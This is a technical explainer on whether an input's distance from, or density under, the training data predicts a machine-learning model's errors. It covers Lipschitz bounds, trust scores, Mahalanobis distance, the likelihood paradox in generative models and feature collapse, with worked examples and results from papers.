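
The usual argument for nearest-neighbour distance is that neither the model's output nor the true answer can change much over a short distance. Mathematicians express this with a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on a function's slope. Moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most L × r.

Let g be the model, f the true function, x a test input and x′ its nearest training example. The gap between truth and model at x equals the gap at x′, plus the change in the truth between the two points, minus the change in the model:

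f(x) − g(x) = [f(x′) − g(x′)] + [f(x) − f(x′)] − [g(x) − g(x′)].

The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes of its parts. If the slope limits are L_f for the truth and L_g for the model, it follows that

error at x ≤ error at x′ + (L_g + L_f) × distance from x to x′.

Suppose the error at the nearest training example is 0.1, the test point is 0.5 away, and the slope is at most 2 for the model and 3 for the target. Between the two points, the model's output can change by at most 1 and the true value by at most 1.5, so the error at the test point is at most 0.1 + (2 + 3) × 0.5 = 2.6.

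The largest possible error is 2.6, but the actual error may be far smaller. It reaches 2.6 only if the model and the true function move in opposite directions, both as steeply as they can. If both rise as steeply as they can, the error is 0.4 or 0.6, depending on whether the model or the true function was higher at the neighbour. If both are flat, the error stays at 0.1 however far away the neighbour is. A greater distance therefore raises the largest possible error but not necessarily the actual error.

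Engineers can still use the cap to decide where to trust a model. In the example, a user who can tolerate an error of 1 should accept only inputs within (1 − 0.1)/5 = 0.18 of a training example with an error of 0.1. In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) used this idea to keep a simulated drone and robot arm in regions where a learned model of their motion was reliable. They put a limit on the slope of the error, f − g. This limit can be much smaller than L_f + L_g because a good model rises and falls with the true function. In their one-dimensional illustration, the limit is 0.1919, no point in the region is more than 0.3633 from a training example, and the largest training error is 0.1161. The error anywhere in the region is therefore at most 0.1919 × 0.3633 + 0.1161, or about 0.186.

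The bound holds for every training point, so one farther away can give a lower cap than the nearest. In the first example, a training point at distance 0.51 with no error would give 5 × 0.51 = 2.55, slightly less than 2.6. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) therefore takes the lowest cap over all the training points.

The slope limit is hard to find because the true function is unknown between the measured points. Knuth and colleagues sampled many pairs of points, recorded the steepest slope in each batch and used extreme value statistics to estimate a limit that is high enough with a chosen probability. That probability is exact only as the batches become infinitely large. The method also assumes measurements without noise, because the slope between two differing measurements of the same input is infinite.

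Even with a valid limit, the cap can be much larger than the actual error. The 2022 paper *DNNR*, which proposes an improved form of nearest-neighbour regression, compared such caps with actual errors on 2,000 test points from an artificial problem. The caps were about ten times as large as the errors. But the errors tended to be smaller where the caps were lower, so the caps were more useful for ranking predictions than for estimating their errors.

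### Class labels jump at boundaries

The argument fails for class labels. Suppose a model must label people as minors or adults, with the boundary at 18. Two people aged 17.99 and 18.01 differ by 0.02 years, but their labels, written as 0 and 1, differ by 1. The slope between them is 50, and it grows without limit as the two ages approach 18. The labeling function therefore has no Lipschitz constant, so a test input can be misclassified however close it is to a correctly classified training example.

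Theorists usually get around this by assuming that the probability of each class changes gradually, even though the labels jump. *Maximum Margin Multiclass Nearest Neighbors* (2014) uses this assumption to limit the chance that an input x and its neighbour have different labels:

chance of different labels ≤ Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) + L × distance,

where pⱼ is the probability of class j at x and L limits how fast these probabilities change. If a blurred photograph has a 90% chance of showing a cat and a 10% chance of showing a dog, the sum is 0.18. With L = 0.5 and a neighbour at distance 0.2, the chance that their labels differ is at most 0.28. A closer neighbour can remove the last 0.1 but not the 0.18, which comes from the ambiguity of the picture.

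This bound applies to a classifier that copies its neighbour's label. Neural networks are not designed to do this, but their labels can closely match those of a nearest-neighbour vote. *DNN or k-NN* (Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, 2018) compared a large image network with a vote among the 30 nearest training images, measured in the network's own last-layer features. The two gave the same label to 99.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images. When the network was wrong, the vote gave the same wrong label 96.5% of the time, so checking whether the neighbours agree with this network would reveal few of its mistakes. The match was much weaker for a simple network with one hidden layer.

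*Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories* (2020) measures how often networks give unfamiliar images the label of the nearest training example. Networks trained to resist small, deliberate changes to their inputs did this more often.

### How more data brings neighbours closer

If errors are smaller near training points, collecting more data should help by shortening the distances, by an amount that depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose n training points are spread evenly through a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The volume per point is 1/n, and a cube with that volume has sides of length n^(−1/d). The typical distance to the nearest training point shrinks at the same rate as n grows.

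*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) combines this rate with the slope argument. If a model fits its n training examples exactly and the slopes are limited, its average loss (the measure of error used in training) falls at least as fast as n^(−1/d), where d is the intrinsic dimension.

They expect the loss of smooth models to fall faster than this. If a model approximates a smooth function well with linear pieces, its error grows with the square of the distance to the nearest training point. A squared-error loss then grows with the fourth power of that distance, so it falls as n^(−4/d). The table compares the two rates.

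| Dimensions | Cut in distance from doubling the data | Data needed to halve the distance | Cut in loss from doubling the data, at the faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times | 94% |
| 2 | 29% | 4 times | 75% |
| 10 | 7% | 1,024 times | 24% |
| 100 | 0.7% | about 10³⁰ times | 3% |

Bahri and colleagues tested the faster rate by training networks to imitate another network with random weights, which let them set the number of dimensions. The results followed the predicted rate. On standard image datasets, where they had to estimate the intrinsic dimension, the relation was less clear.

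Guaranteeing a small error can require a lot of data. For nearest-neighbour regression with noisy measurements, *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) gives a number of training points that is enough to keep the error within ε. This number grows roughly as 1/ε^(d+2), where d is the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving ε multiplies it by 2¹², or about 4,000.

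Classification error can fall much faster than the distances shrink, because a vote among neighbours is correct whenever most of them have the right label, even if they are not close. Yang and Zhang (2023), in *Two Phases of Scaling Laws for Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, show this on artificial data with two features that determine the label and eight that are noise. The error fell quickly as they added data when the class boundary was parallel to one of the axes, but when the boundary was tilted, it fell quickly only at first. Similarly, in tests on small images, the error on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) initially fell as fast as the error on MNIST (digits), but then fell more slowly. The number of dimensions alone therefore does not determine how much a classifier gains from more data.

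### Turning distance into a probability of error

The slope bound gives only a maximum. Bisla, Saridena and Choromanska (2021), in *A Theoretical-Empirical Approach to Estimating Sample Complexity of DNNs*, replace it with a direct assumption about how likely a network is to be wrong:

probability of error = min(1, distance / δ).

Distance is measured to the nearest training example in the network's learned features, and δ is a radius beyond which the network is always wrong. At half that radius, it is wrong half the time. The network is also assumed to make no errors on its training data.

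Averaging this probability over the test inputs gives an estimate of the overall error rate. Suppose 100 training points are scattered at random along a line of length 1. The average gap between neighbouring points is 0.01, but a random test point is more likely to fall in a wide gap than in a narrow one, so the gap it falls in is about 0.02 wide on average. Its average distance to the nearest training point is a quarter of that, 0.005. If δ is 0.05, the predicted error rate is 0.005/0.05, or 10%. With n training points in d dimensions, the estimate is proportional to 1/(δn^(1/d)).

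To find d, Bisla and colleagues forced a trained network's features through a narrow layer and looked for the width beyond which accuracy stopped improving. They chose two dimensions for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes), three for ImageNet, and one for a driving task in which the network predicts the steering angle. These values are far lower than the number of features, so the formula predicts large gains from more data. With two dimensions, it predicts that doubling the data cuts the error rate by 29%.

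They chose δ to match the error rates of networks trained on less than half the data, then predicted the error rates for larger training sets. The predictions followed the measured curves closely, which is good evidence that the formula describes the average error. But this does not show that an image twice as far from its nearest neighbour is twice as likely to be misclassified, because replacing the distance with its square gave similar results.

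The fitted values of δ also show why a distance threshold chosen for one network may not work for another. On CIFAR-10, δ was 0.890 for a VGG-16 network and 0.262 for a ResNet-18. At a distance of 0.3, the formula gives a 34% chance of error for the VGG-16 and 100% for the ResNet-18. Part of the difference is due to scale, since the VGG-16's features were about five times as spread out.

### Error plotted against distance

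Philipsen and Moeslund (2020) work on automating slaughterhouses, where a robot has to detect when it needs a person's help to avoid a bad cut. In *Prediction Confidence from Neighbors*, they trained an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct point clouds (sets of 3D points that describe a surface). They then plotted the reconstruction error of each new point cloud against its distance to the nearest training example, measured in the compressed features.

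Error rose clearly with distance. The paper proposes setting a distance threshold according to how much error a factory can accept or how much human help is available, then having people label the rejected examples and adding them to the training set. It also uses the threshold to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which is a different task.

The evidence is one plot, with no rank correlation or comparison with other scores. The plot shows the autoencoder's error, but the robot relies on a separate model to predict where to place the tool. An object whose point cloud is hard to reconstruct may still be easy to cut, so the plot does not establish that distance predicts bad cuts.

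### The trust score

For classifiers, the distance to the nearest training example leaves out something important, namely whether that example belongs to the class the model predicted. The trust score of Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, uses this information:

trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class.

The method measures each distance to the closest training example of that class. It can first discard a fraction of each class's examples, those in sparse areas, because they may be outliers or mislabeled.

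Suppose a model labels two photographs as cats. The first is at distance 4 from the nearest cat in the training data and 12 from the nearest example of any other class, so its score is 12/4 = 3. The second is at distance 2 from the nearest cat and 1.8 from the nearest dog, so its score is 1.8/2 = 0.9. The second scores lower because it lies near the boundary between cats and dogs, while the first is much closer to cats than to any other class. Absolute distance would instead rank the first as riskier, because it is farther from the training data. A score below 1 means that the nearest training example belongs to a different class from the one the model chose.

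A ratio also does not depend on the overall scale of the features, so multiplying every distance by ten leaves the score unchanged. But it ignores absolute distance. A meaningless image at a distance of 400 from the nearest cat and 1,200 from the nearest other class would also score 3.

Jiang and colleagues tested the trust score on five public datasets with few features, using a neural network, a random forest and logistic regression on each. They ranked the test examples by trust score and by the model's own confidence, then checked how many of the highest-ranked predictions were right and how many of the lowest-ranked were wrong. The trust score did better than the model's confidence throughout. It also did better than a ratio of the distances to the two closest classes that did not use the model's prediction. This suggests much of the trust score's value comes from comparing the neighbours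 with the prediction.

The trust score's advantage shrank as the model became more accurate, and for larger image collections there was little or none. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), the trust score did about as well as confidence or slightly better, and on CIFAR-100 the result was essentially negative. It made little difference which of the network's final layers supplied the features. The finding of Cohen and colleagues probably explains this, because if a network's predictions already match those of its nearest neighbours in learned features, comparing the two adds little. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) instead trains a model to combine the similarity of the neighbours with the classifier's own output.

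Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, the model disagrees with the best possible classifier when the score is very low and agrees with it when the score is very high. Even the best possible classifier makes mistakes on ambiguous inputs, so the theorem does not guarantee that the score will detect every kind of error.

### When the farther inputs are the answerable ones

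All these methods assume that nearby training examples are the ones that matter for a prediction. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case where this is false. The function to learn is sin(u), where u = x² + y² is the squared distance from the origin, so its values repeat whenever u grows by 2π. The 1,200 training points come from a quarter of a ring with radii between 1 and 2.2, where u runs from 1 to 4.84. The test points have radii between 2.2 and 4, where u runs from 4.84 to 16.

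Anyone who knows that the function repeats can answer 56.3% of the far queries from the training data. For example, the function has the same value at u = 8 as at u = 8 − 2π ≈ 1.72, which is within the training range. The other 43.7% fall in the part of the cycle outside the training range.

Answerable queries are farther from the training data than unanswerable ones, with a mean distance to the nearest training point of 1.16 compared with 0.82. This is because the gap in the cycle begins at the outer edge of the training ring, and the first answerable band starts only at a radius of about 2.7. Treating a small distance as a sign that the training data determine the answer separates answerable from unanswerable queries with an AUROC of 0.31, which is worse than guessing.

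Rocha and colleagues also trained six neural networks on the task, and these did badly everywhere outside the ring. Their error was 4.43 on the answerable queries, which were farther from the training data, and 4.21 on the rest, although the true values stay between −1 and 1. The networks were thus slightly worse on the farther group, as one would expect. The counterexample concerns what a model can infer from the training data once it has found the right rule. A search through possible formulas found that rule, and its error on the answerable queries was about 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error.

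The task is highly artificial. It has two inputs, no noise and an exact period, and the search could use sine as a building block. Without sine, the search returned a wrong formula. The division into answerable and unanswerable queries is also somewhat contrived, because it relies on knowing the period but not the shape of the curve. A model with the full formula could answer every query.

Distance would separate the two groups almost perfectly if the descriptor were each point's position in the cycle (the remainder of u after division by 2π). The answerable queries would then lie among the training points, and the others would lie outside them. But choosing that descriptor requires knowing the rule in advance.

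## Density and covariance scores

A single stray training example can make an input's nearest-neighbour distance misleadingly small. Averaging the distances to several neighbours is one remedy. A density score can be another, because it accounts for all the training data around the input.

### Kernel density estimation

Kernel density estimation places a small bump over every training example and adds up the heights of all the bumps at the test input. With bell-shaped bumps, the formula is

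density at x = (1/n) Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2b²) / (b√(2π))^d,

where x₁, …, xₙ are the training examples and d is the number of features. The bandwidth b sets the width of the bumps. A training example at distance b adds 61% as much as one at distance zero, and one at distance 3b adds only 1%.

The bandwidth b can determine which of two inputs gets the higher density. The section on nearest neighbours compared two inputs. The first had a stray neighbour at distance 0.1 and four others at 5 or more, and the second had five neighbours between 2 and 2.4. With b = 1, the exponential terms add up to 1.00 for the first input and 0.46 for the second, so the first has the higher density. With b = 2, the sums are 1.13 and 2.73, so the second does.

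At a very small bandwidth, the closest example outweighs all the others, so the ranking is the same as for nearest-neighbour distance. At a very large bandwidth, the ranking depends only on the distance to the mean of the training data. A fixed bandwidth may be too narrow for sparse regions and too wide for dense ones. One remedy is to widen the bump at each test input until it covers k training examples. In the simplest version, the density is k/n divided by the volume of a ball that reaches the kth neighbour. Ranking inputs by this density is the same as ranking them by the distance to the kth neighbour.

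Kernel density estimation is less useful in high dimensions. In the earlier example with 300 features, the typical distance between two examples was 24.5. With a bandwidth of 1, a training example at distance 21 contributes eight times as much to the sum as one at 21.1. A few of the closest examples therefore determine the result, and the density provides little information beyond nearest-neighbour distance.

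An accurate estimate of the density also needs a lot of data. Even with the best bandwidth, the average squared error of an estimate from n points in d dimensions falls only as n^(−4/(d+4)). Halving the error takes 2.4 times as much data in one dimension, 11 times as much in ten dimensions and 67 million times as much in 100. A rough estimate can still rank inputs usefully. Zeni and colleagues, for example, found that their atomic models had larger errors in sparser regions.

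### Mahalanobis distance

Another way to cope with many dimensions is to assume a simple shape for the data. Mahalanobis distance treats the training data as one elliptical cloud and measures how far an input is from the centre, relative to the spread of the cloud in that direction:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here μ is the mean of the training data and Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. One can get the same result by finding the directions along which the data are uncorrelated, dividing the squared distance along each direction by the variance in that direction, and adding up the results.

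Height and arm span, for example, are strongly correlated, say at 0.9. Someone two standard deviations above average in both then has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1 from the mean, while someone two above in height and two below in arm span has a distance of 8.9. Only dividing each feature by its standard deviation would put both people 2.8 from the mean, because it ignores the correlation.

If the data follow a multidimensional bell curve, the logarithm of the density is a constant minus D²/2, where D is the Mahalanobis distance, so inputs at a greater distance always have a lower density. If the data form two separate clouds, however, their overall mean lies in the gap between them. An input at that mean has a distance of zero even though no training examples are near it.

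Classifiers tend to form one cluster per class in their learned features, so researchers usually measure the distance to the closest class mean instead. Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, give the standard formula,

D² = minimum over classes c of (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c),

where μ_c is the mean of class c and all classes share one covariance matrix. They also explain why it can fail with a network that was pretrained for a different task. The new training data may barely use some of the network's features, so their variance in some directions is close to zero. If that variance is 0.0001, a random deviation of 0.1 adds 100 to D², whereas a training example adds about 1 per direction on average. Bolluyt and Comaniciu remove the directions with the least variance and keep enough of them to cover 95% or 99% of the total. The drawback is that an unfamiliar input may differ from the training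 data only in the directions they remove.

Distance to the closest class also does not measure ambiguity between classes. Suppose two equally common classes have means at 0 and 2 on a single feature, each with a standard deviation of 1. An input at 1 is one standard deviation from both means, and either label has a 50% chance of being wrong. An input at −3 is three standard deviations from the closest mean, but the label of that class has only a 0.03% chance of being wrong.

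### Linear regression, where distance gives the error variance

There is one case in which Mahalanobis distance gives the variance of the prediction error exactly. Suppose an engineer hangs n weights from a spring, measures its length each time and fits a straight line by least squares. Each measurement contains independent noise with variance σ². The fitted line passes through the mean weight x̄ and the mean length ȳ, so

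prediction at x = ȳ + slope × (x − x̄).

When the engineer compares this prediction with a new measurement at x, the error has three uncorrelated sources:

- The mean length ȳ averages n noisy measurements, so its noise has variance σ²/n.
- The noise in the slope has variance σ²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)². The formula multiplies the slope by (x − x̄), which contributes σ²(x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².
- The new measurement has its own noise, with variance σ².

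The sum Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² is n − 1 times the sample variance of the weights, so the contribution of the slope equals σ²D²/(n − 1). Adding the three parts gives

variance of the prediction error = σ²(1 + h), with h = 1/n + D²/(n − 1).

Statisticians call h the leverage. The formula also holds for several features if D uses their sample covariance matrix. For the triangle of training points in the section on convex hulls, h is the sum of the squared weights. It is 0.45 for the point inside the hull at (1.9, 1.9) and 1.1 for the point outside it at (4.2, 0).

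Suppose the engineer uses weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 kg and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 mm.

| New weight | D | Leverage h | Standard deviation of the prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 kg | 0 | 0.2 | 2.19 mm |
| 5 kg | 1.26 | 0.6 | 2.53 mm |
| 9 kg | 3.79 | 3.8 | 4.38 mm |

The typical error at 9 kg is twice that at 3 kg. If the engineer measures each of the five weights 100 times, 9 kg is still about as far from the data (D = 4.24), but its leverage falls to 0.038 and the typical error to 2.04 mm, only 2% more than at 3 kg. Even where the formula is exact, distance adds little to the error once there is enough data to estimate the line precisely.

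The derivation relies on several assumptions that neural networks usually break:

- The true relation has the same form as the model. If the spring stretches permanently above 7 kg, the prediction for 9 kg is off by an amount that the formula leaves out.
- The noise has the same variance everywhere. In a set of photographs, some are much more ambiguous than others.
- The features do not depend on the measured outcomes. A network learns its features from the training labels, so its fit to those labels has already shaped the covariance matrix.
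- Only one set of parameters fits the data best. Large networks can often fit their training data in many ways that give different predictions elsewhere.
- The outcome is a quantity. A class label is either right or wrong, and noise in the model's output matters only if it changes the predicted class.

### Counting training data across a network's regions

Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, developed a density score based on how a network processes its inputs. It applies to networks built from ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. Each unit is therefore either off or on for a given image, and the patterns of off and on units divide the input space into regions. Within each region, the network computes a single linear function.

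The simplest score would count the training examples in the test image's region. But a deep network has so many regions that a test image almost always falls in an empty one. Ji and colleagues therefore also count examples in other regions, with a weight that depends on the number m of units that differ between the two patterns:

weight = exp(−m² / 2ρ²).

This is kernel density estimation with patterns in place of coordinates, and ρ is the bandwidth.

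For instance, suppose a network has three units, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Ten training examples have the pattern 111 and five have 100. With ρ = 1, a region that differs from the test image's pattern in one unit has a weight of 0.61, and one that differs in all three has a weight of 0.01. A test image with the pattern 110 differs from both groups in one unit, so its weighted count is 15 × 0.61, or 9.1. For an image with the pattern 000, the count is 3.1. Neither image's region contains any training examples, but the first image's weighted count is about three times as high because more of the training data is in nearby regions.

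Dividing each count by the total over all patterns gives a density P for each region. Ji and colleagues prove that, with probability greater than 1 − δ,

expected error ≤ weighted training error + (1/P) × √(ln(2/δ) / 2N),

where N is the number of training examples. The weighted training error is a weighted average of the network's mistakes on training examples in and around the region. If the network makes no mistakes on its training data, only the second term remains, and it doubles whenever the density halves.

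The bound applies to a smoothed error that mixes a region's errors with those of other regions, so it does not strictly limit the error in that region. The bound can also be far above 1, the largest possible error. It is useful only for ranking inputs, and Ji and colleagues chose ρ and δ on validation images to make the ranking as good as possible. To keep the computation manageable, they used only the pattern of the last ReLU layer.

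They tested the score on two image networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, each trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. To measure the benefit of rejecting the worst-scored images, they averaged the accuracy of the accepted predictions over many thresholds. For VGG16 on CIFAR-100, this average was 90.4%, compared with 70.4% without rejection, and the paper highlights this gain of 20 percentage points. The gain was 17 points for ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 and about 7 points for both networks on CIFAR-10, where both were over 90% accurate without rejection.

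The average includes strict thresholds that reject most of the images. Rejecting only the worst-scored tenth could raise the VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-100 to at most 78%, even if every rejected prediction were wrong.

The table gives the AUROC of the density bound and three other scores for predicting errors. Entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its predicted probability over the classes. Class distance combines the distances to the nearest class in several layers of the network. The last row is the density from a residual flow, a kind of generative model.

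| Score | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | CIFAR-100, VGG16 | CIFAR-100, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density bound | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Entropy | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Class distance | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Residual flow density | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The density bound predicted errors well, but entropy did about as well and takes much less computation. Unlike entropy, the bound also works for models that output a quantity instead of class probabilities. Class distance was slightly worse than guessing for both ResNet50s.

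The density bound was better than entropy at measuring how unfamiliar an image was, but not at predicting errors. Ji and colleagues gave CIFAR-100 images to a network trained on CIFAR-10, which consists mostly of mammals and vehicles. Images of other kinds of things tended to score as less reliable, with a correlation of 0.51 for the bound and 0.25 for entropy.

### Generative models and foreign images

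The residual flow's poor result is an example of a wider problem. Generative models learn to produce new examples that resemble their training data, and many can also compute the density, or likelihood, of any input. A flow model does this by converting an image into simple random noise through reversible steps, then multiplying the density of the noise by a factor for how much the steps stretch or compress the space around the image. Training raises the likelihood of the training images, so one would expect images unlike them to have a lower likelihood.

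Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a model can assign higher likelihoods to images from a different dataset than to test images from the dataset it was trained on. They trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. The average was 3.46 for CIFAR-10 test images and 2.39 for images of house numbers from SVHN. Over the 3,072 colour values in an image, this difference makes the density of a typical house-number image about 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

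Nalisnick and colleagues found the same effect in two other types of generative model, and in a Glow trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. Averaging the likelihoods of five models did not help. The effect did not occur in the reverse direction, as a Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

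### Why foreign images get high likelihoods

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the effect to the spread of the data. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them, so they lie closer to the centre of the distribution. Even a perfect model of the training data can assign higher density to such data. For example, if the training data follow a standard bell curve in every dimension and the foreign data have the same mean but half the standard deviation, the average log density is 0.375 higher per dimension for the foreign data. Consistent with this explanation, the likelihood of both datasets rose when the researchers made the images greyer.

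High density also does not mean that many examples lie nearby. In 300 dimensions, the density of a standard normal distribution peaks at the centre, but nearly all samples lie at a distance of about 17 from it. The region that contains almost all the samples is called the typical set. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore tests whether inputs have typical likelihoods under the model rather than high ones. This test fails when images from a different dataset also have typical likelihoods, as CIFAR images did under a Glow model trained on photographs of faces.

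Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, show how a model can give a high density to images unlike its training data yet never generate any. For example, a model's samples might fall in either a thin disc, with a spread of 1 in two directions and 0.0001 in the third, or a thin thread, with a spread of 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in the other two. Even if only one sample in 1,000 falls in the thread, the density at its centre is ten times the density at the disc's centre, because the thread's volume is so much smaller. Simple images vary in fewer ways than complex ones, so they can occupy such a thin region.

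This explains how the effect is possible, but not why models put a high density on those particular images. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) attributes the high density to the design of flow models, which tends to give high likelihood to most structured images at once. Flows do have the capacity to separate two datasets, since they can do it when researchers explicitly train them to.

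In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) found a similar preference in several kinds of networks. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images twice, once with the highest density first and once with the smallest JPEG file first, since JPEG file size is a rough measure of simplicity. The rank correlation was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.58 for I-JEPA, which learns features without generating images. The main exception was DINOv2, another feature-learning network, whose density ranking was almost unrelated to those of most of the other models.

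Lu and colleagues then retrained two of the models on a single complex image. For iGPT, another pixel-by-pixel model, the new density rankings had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.96 with the original ranking. For Glow, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.89. A ranking that stays almost the same without 49,999 of the 50,000 training images can contain little information about distance from them.

Such a density could still predict errors if simple images were easier to classify, but the results of Ji and colleagues suggest that this helps only slightly. Their residual flow also assigned much higher likelihoods to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, and its AUROC for errors on CIFAR-10 was between 0.52 and 0.58. Some corrections bring back a form of distance. For example, *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) perturbs an input more strongly the less it resembles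 stored in-distribution examples, then computes its likelihood. The method is meant to detect out-of-distribution inputs, not errors.

### Recent tests on errors

Much of the recent work on Mahalanobis and density scores tests only whether they detect foreign inputs. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) also tests whether these scores detect misclassified images from the same source as the training data. It compares 22 scores, including two versions of Mahalanobis distance, on four image datasets. Scores based on the predicted class probabilities did best, both for a convolutional network trained from scratch and for pretrained vision transformers. This result is expected if most misclassified images lie between two classes, as in the example with means at 0 and 2, rather than far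 from every class.

Distance can also fail to predict errors on inputs from a new source. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained networks to classify objects in simulated radar images with heavy random noise. They measured each test image's distance to its nearest training example in the networks' learned features, and flagged the image as an outlier if this distance was larger than for 99% of a reference set of noisy images.

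For the four networks they examined closely, this rule flagged 48% to 92% of the simulated images without noise as outliers, but accuracy on them remained high. It flagged only 16% to 32% of real radar images taken from similar angles, yet accuracy on those was lower. On a small set of real images from a steeper angle, the network with the most outliers, 96%, was also the most accurate of the four. Accuracy on the simulated images probably stayed high because removing the noise, which made them unlike the training data, also made the objects easier to recognise.

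## Distances in learned features compared with distances in raw inputs

With any distance measure, switching between raw inputs, a descriptor and learned features can change which of two inputs is farther from the training data. Distances in learned features often predict errors better because training adapts the features to the task, but the same adaptation can place an unfamiliar input close to the training data.

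### How training changes distances

An image classifier usually ends with a linear layer, which computes a weighted sum of the learned features for each class. For this layer to work, training has to move examples of different classes apart. Examples of the same class can stay together, so the differences between them tend to shrink.

Suppose two numbers describe a photograph, one for the animal's shape and one for the background. A test photograph of a cat has the same shape value as a training photograph of another cat, but their background values differ by 10. The test photograph has the same background value as a training photograph of a dog, but their shape values differ by 2. In these raw numbers, the dog is closer. If training multiplies the shape value by 5 and the background value by 0.1, the distance to the dog becomes 10 and the distance to the other cat becomes 1.

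Yousefzadeh compared pixel space with a network's 64 learned features on CIFAR-10. For each test image, he found the closest point in the convex hull of the training set and the training images whose weighted average gives that point. Of those training images, 27% had the same label as the test image when he used pixels, and 78% did when he used the learned features.

Learned features also make it easier to bound the error using slopes, as in the section on nearest neighbours. That bound requires the model's maximum slope, which is hard to find for a whole network. Only the linear layer comes after the learned features, and its maximum slope is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch any vector. For Yousefzadeh's network, changing the features by a distance of 1 changes the class scores by at most 6.122. The bound also requires the slope of the true answer, which is still unknown.

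A third advantage is that learned features often have few effective dimensions, which leaves more contrast between near and far examples. Bonnasse-Gahot found that more accurate networks needed fewer dimensions, and that distance separated their right and wrong predictions more clearly.

### When a dropped coordinate matters

Ignoring a difference between inputs helps only if that difference doesn't change the right answer. Suppose a model predicts a car's braking distance from two numbers. The first is speed in units of 10 km/h, and the second is 0 for every car in the training data. The training points are (3, 0), (5, 0) and (7, 0), and the model interpolates linearly between their braking distances.

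The learned feature is speed alone. The second number is always 0 in the training data, so a weight on it cannot reduce the training error, and the usual penalty on large weights shrinks the weight to 0. The table shows two test cars. The second number is the shade of the car's paint in one version of the example and the amount of ice on the road in the other.

| Test car | Raw distance | Learned distance | Error if the second number is paint | Error if it is ice |
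|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.6 m | 0.6 m |
| (5, 4) | 4 | 0 | 0 m | 84 m |

In the learned features, the car at (5, 4) coincides with the training point for 50 km/h, so the model predicts the dry-road stopping distance of 14 m. That is correct if the second number describes paint, but if it describes ice, the car needs about 98 m. Learned distance therefore ranks the two errors correctly in the paint case, while raw distance does so in the ice case. We can't tell from the training data which case applies, because the second number never varied. If the training cars had come in many shades and stopped equally well, the data would have justified ignoring paint.

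The ice case is an example of feature collapse. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), a tutorial, explains that feature collapse maps some out-of-distribution inputs to the same learned features as familiar ones, which leads to overconfident predictions. Feature collapse also invalidates the slope argument. Two cars with identical learned features need 14 m and 98 m to stop, so no finite slope can relate stopping distance to learned distance. In raw inputs, the slope between the two cars is 21 m per unit.

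A network can classify test data accurately even when its features have collapsed. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares two networks on a toy problem with two crescents of points. Both classified about 99% of the points correctly, but the features of one had collapsed. Ordinary test data come from the same source as the training data, so they rarely vary in the directions that a collapsed network has dropped.

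### Errors that lie close to the wrong examples

A network chooses a label using only the learned features of the input, so if it labels a dog as a cat, the dog's features must lie on the cat side of the decision boundary. They may be close to those of cats in the training data, which makes the distance to the training data small even though the label is wrong. This misplacement problem does not affect distance in raw inputs, because an input's position in pixel space does not depend on the network.

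Misclassified images probably often sit among training images of the wrong class in a network's learned features. Cohen and colleagues found that when their network mislabelled an image, a vote among the nearest training images almost always gave the same wrong label. This finding doesn't show that those neighbours were unusually close.

Yousefzadeh made small changes to a correctly classified test image until the network mislabelled it as an airplane. These changes reduced the image's distance from the training hull in learned features from 0.845 to 0.640. Its distance to the nearest decision boundary also fell, from 2.494 to 0.0001, so measuring that distance would have revealed the change. He found that standard methods for making such adversarial images generally move them towards the training hull.

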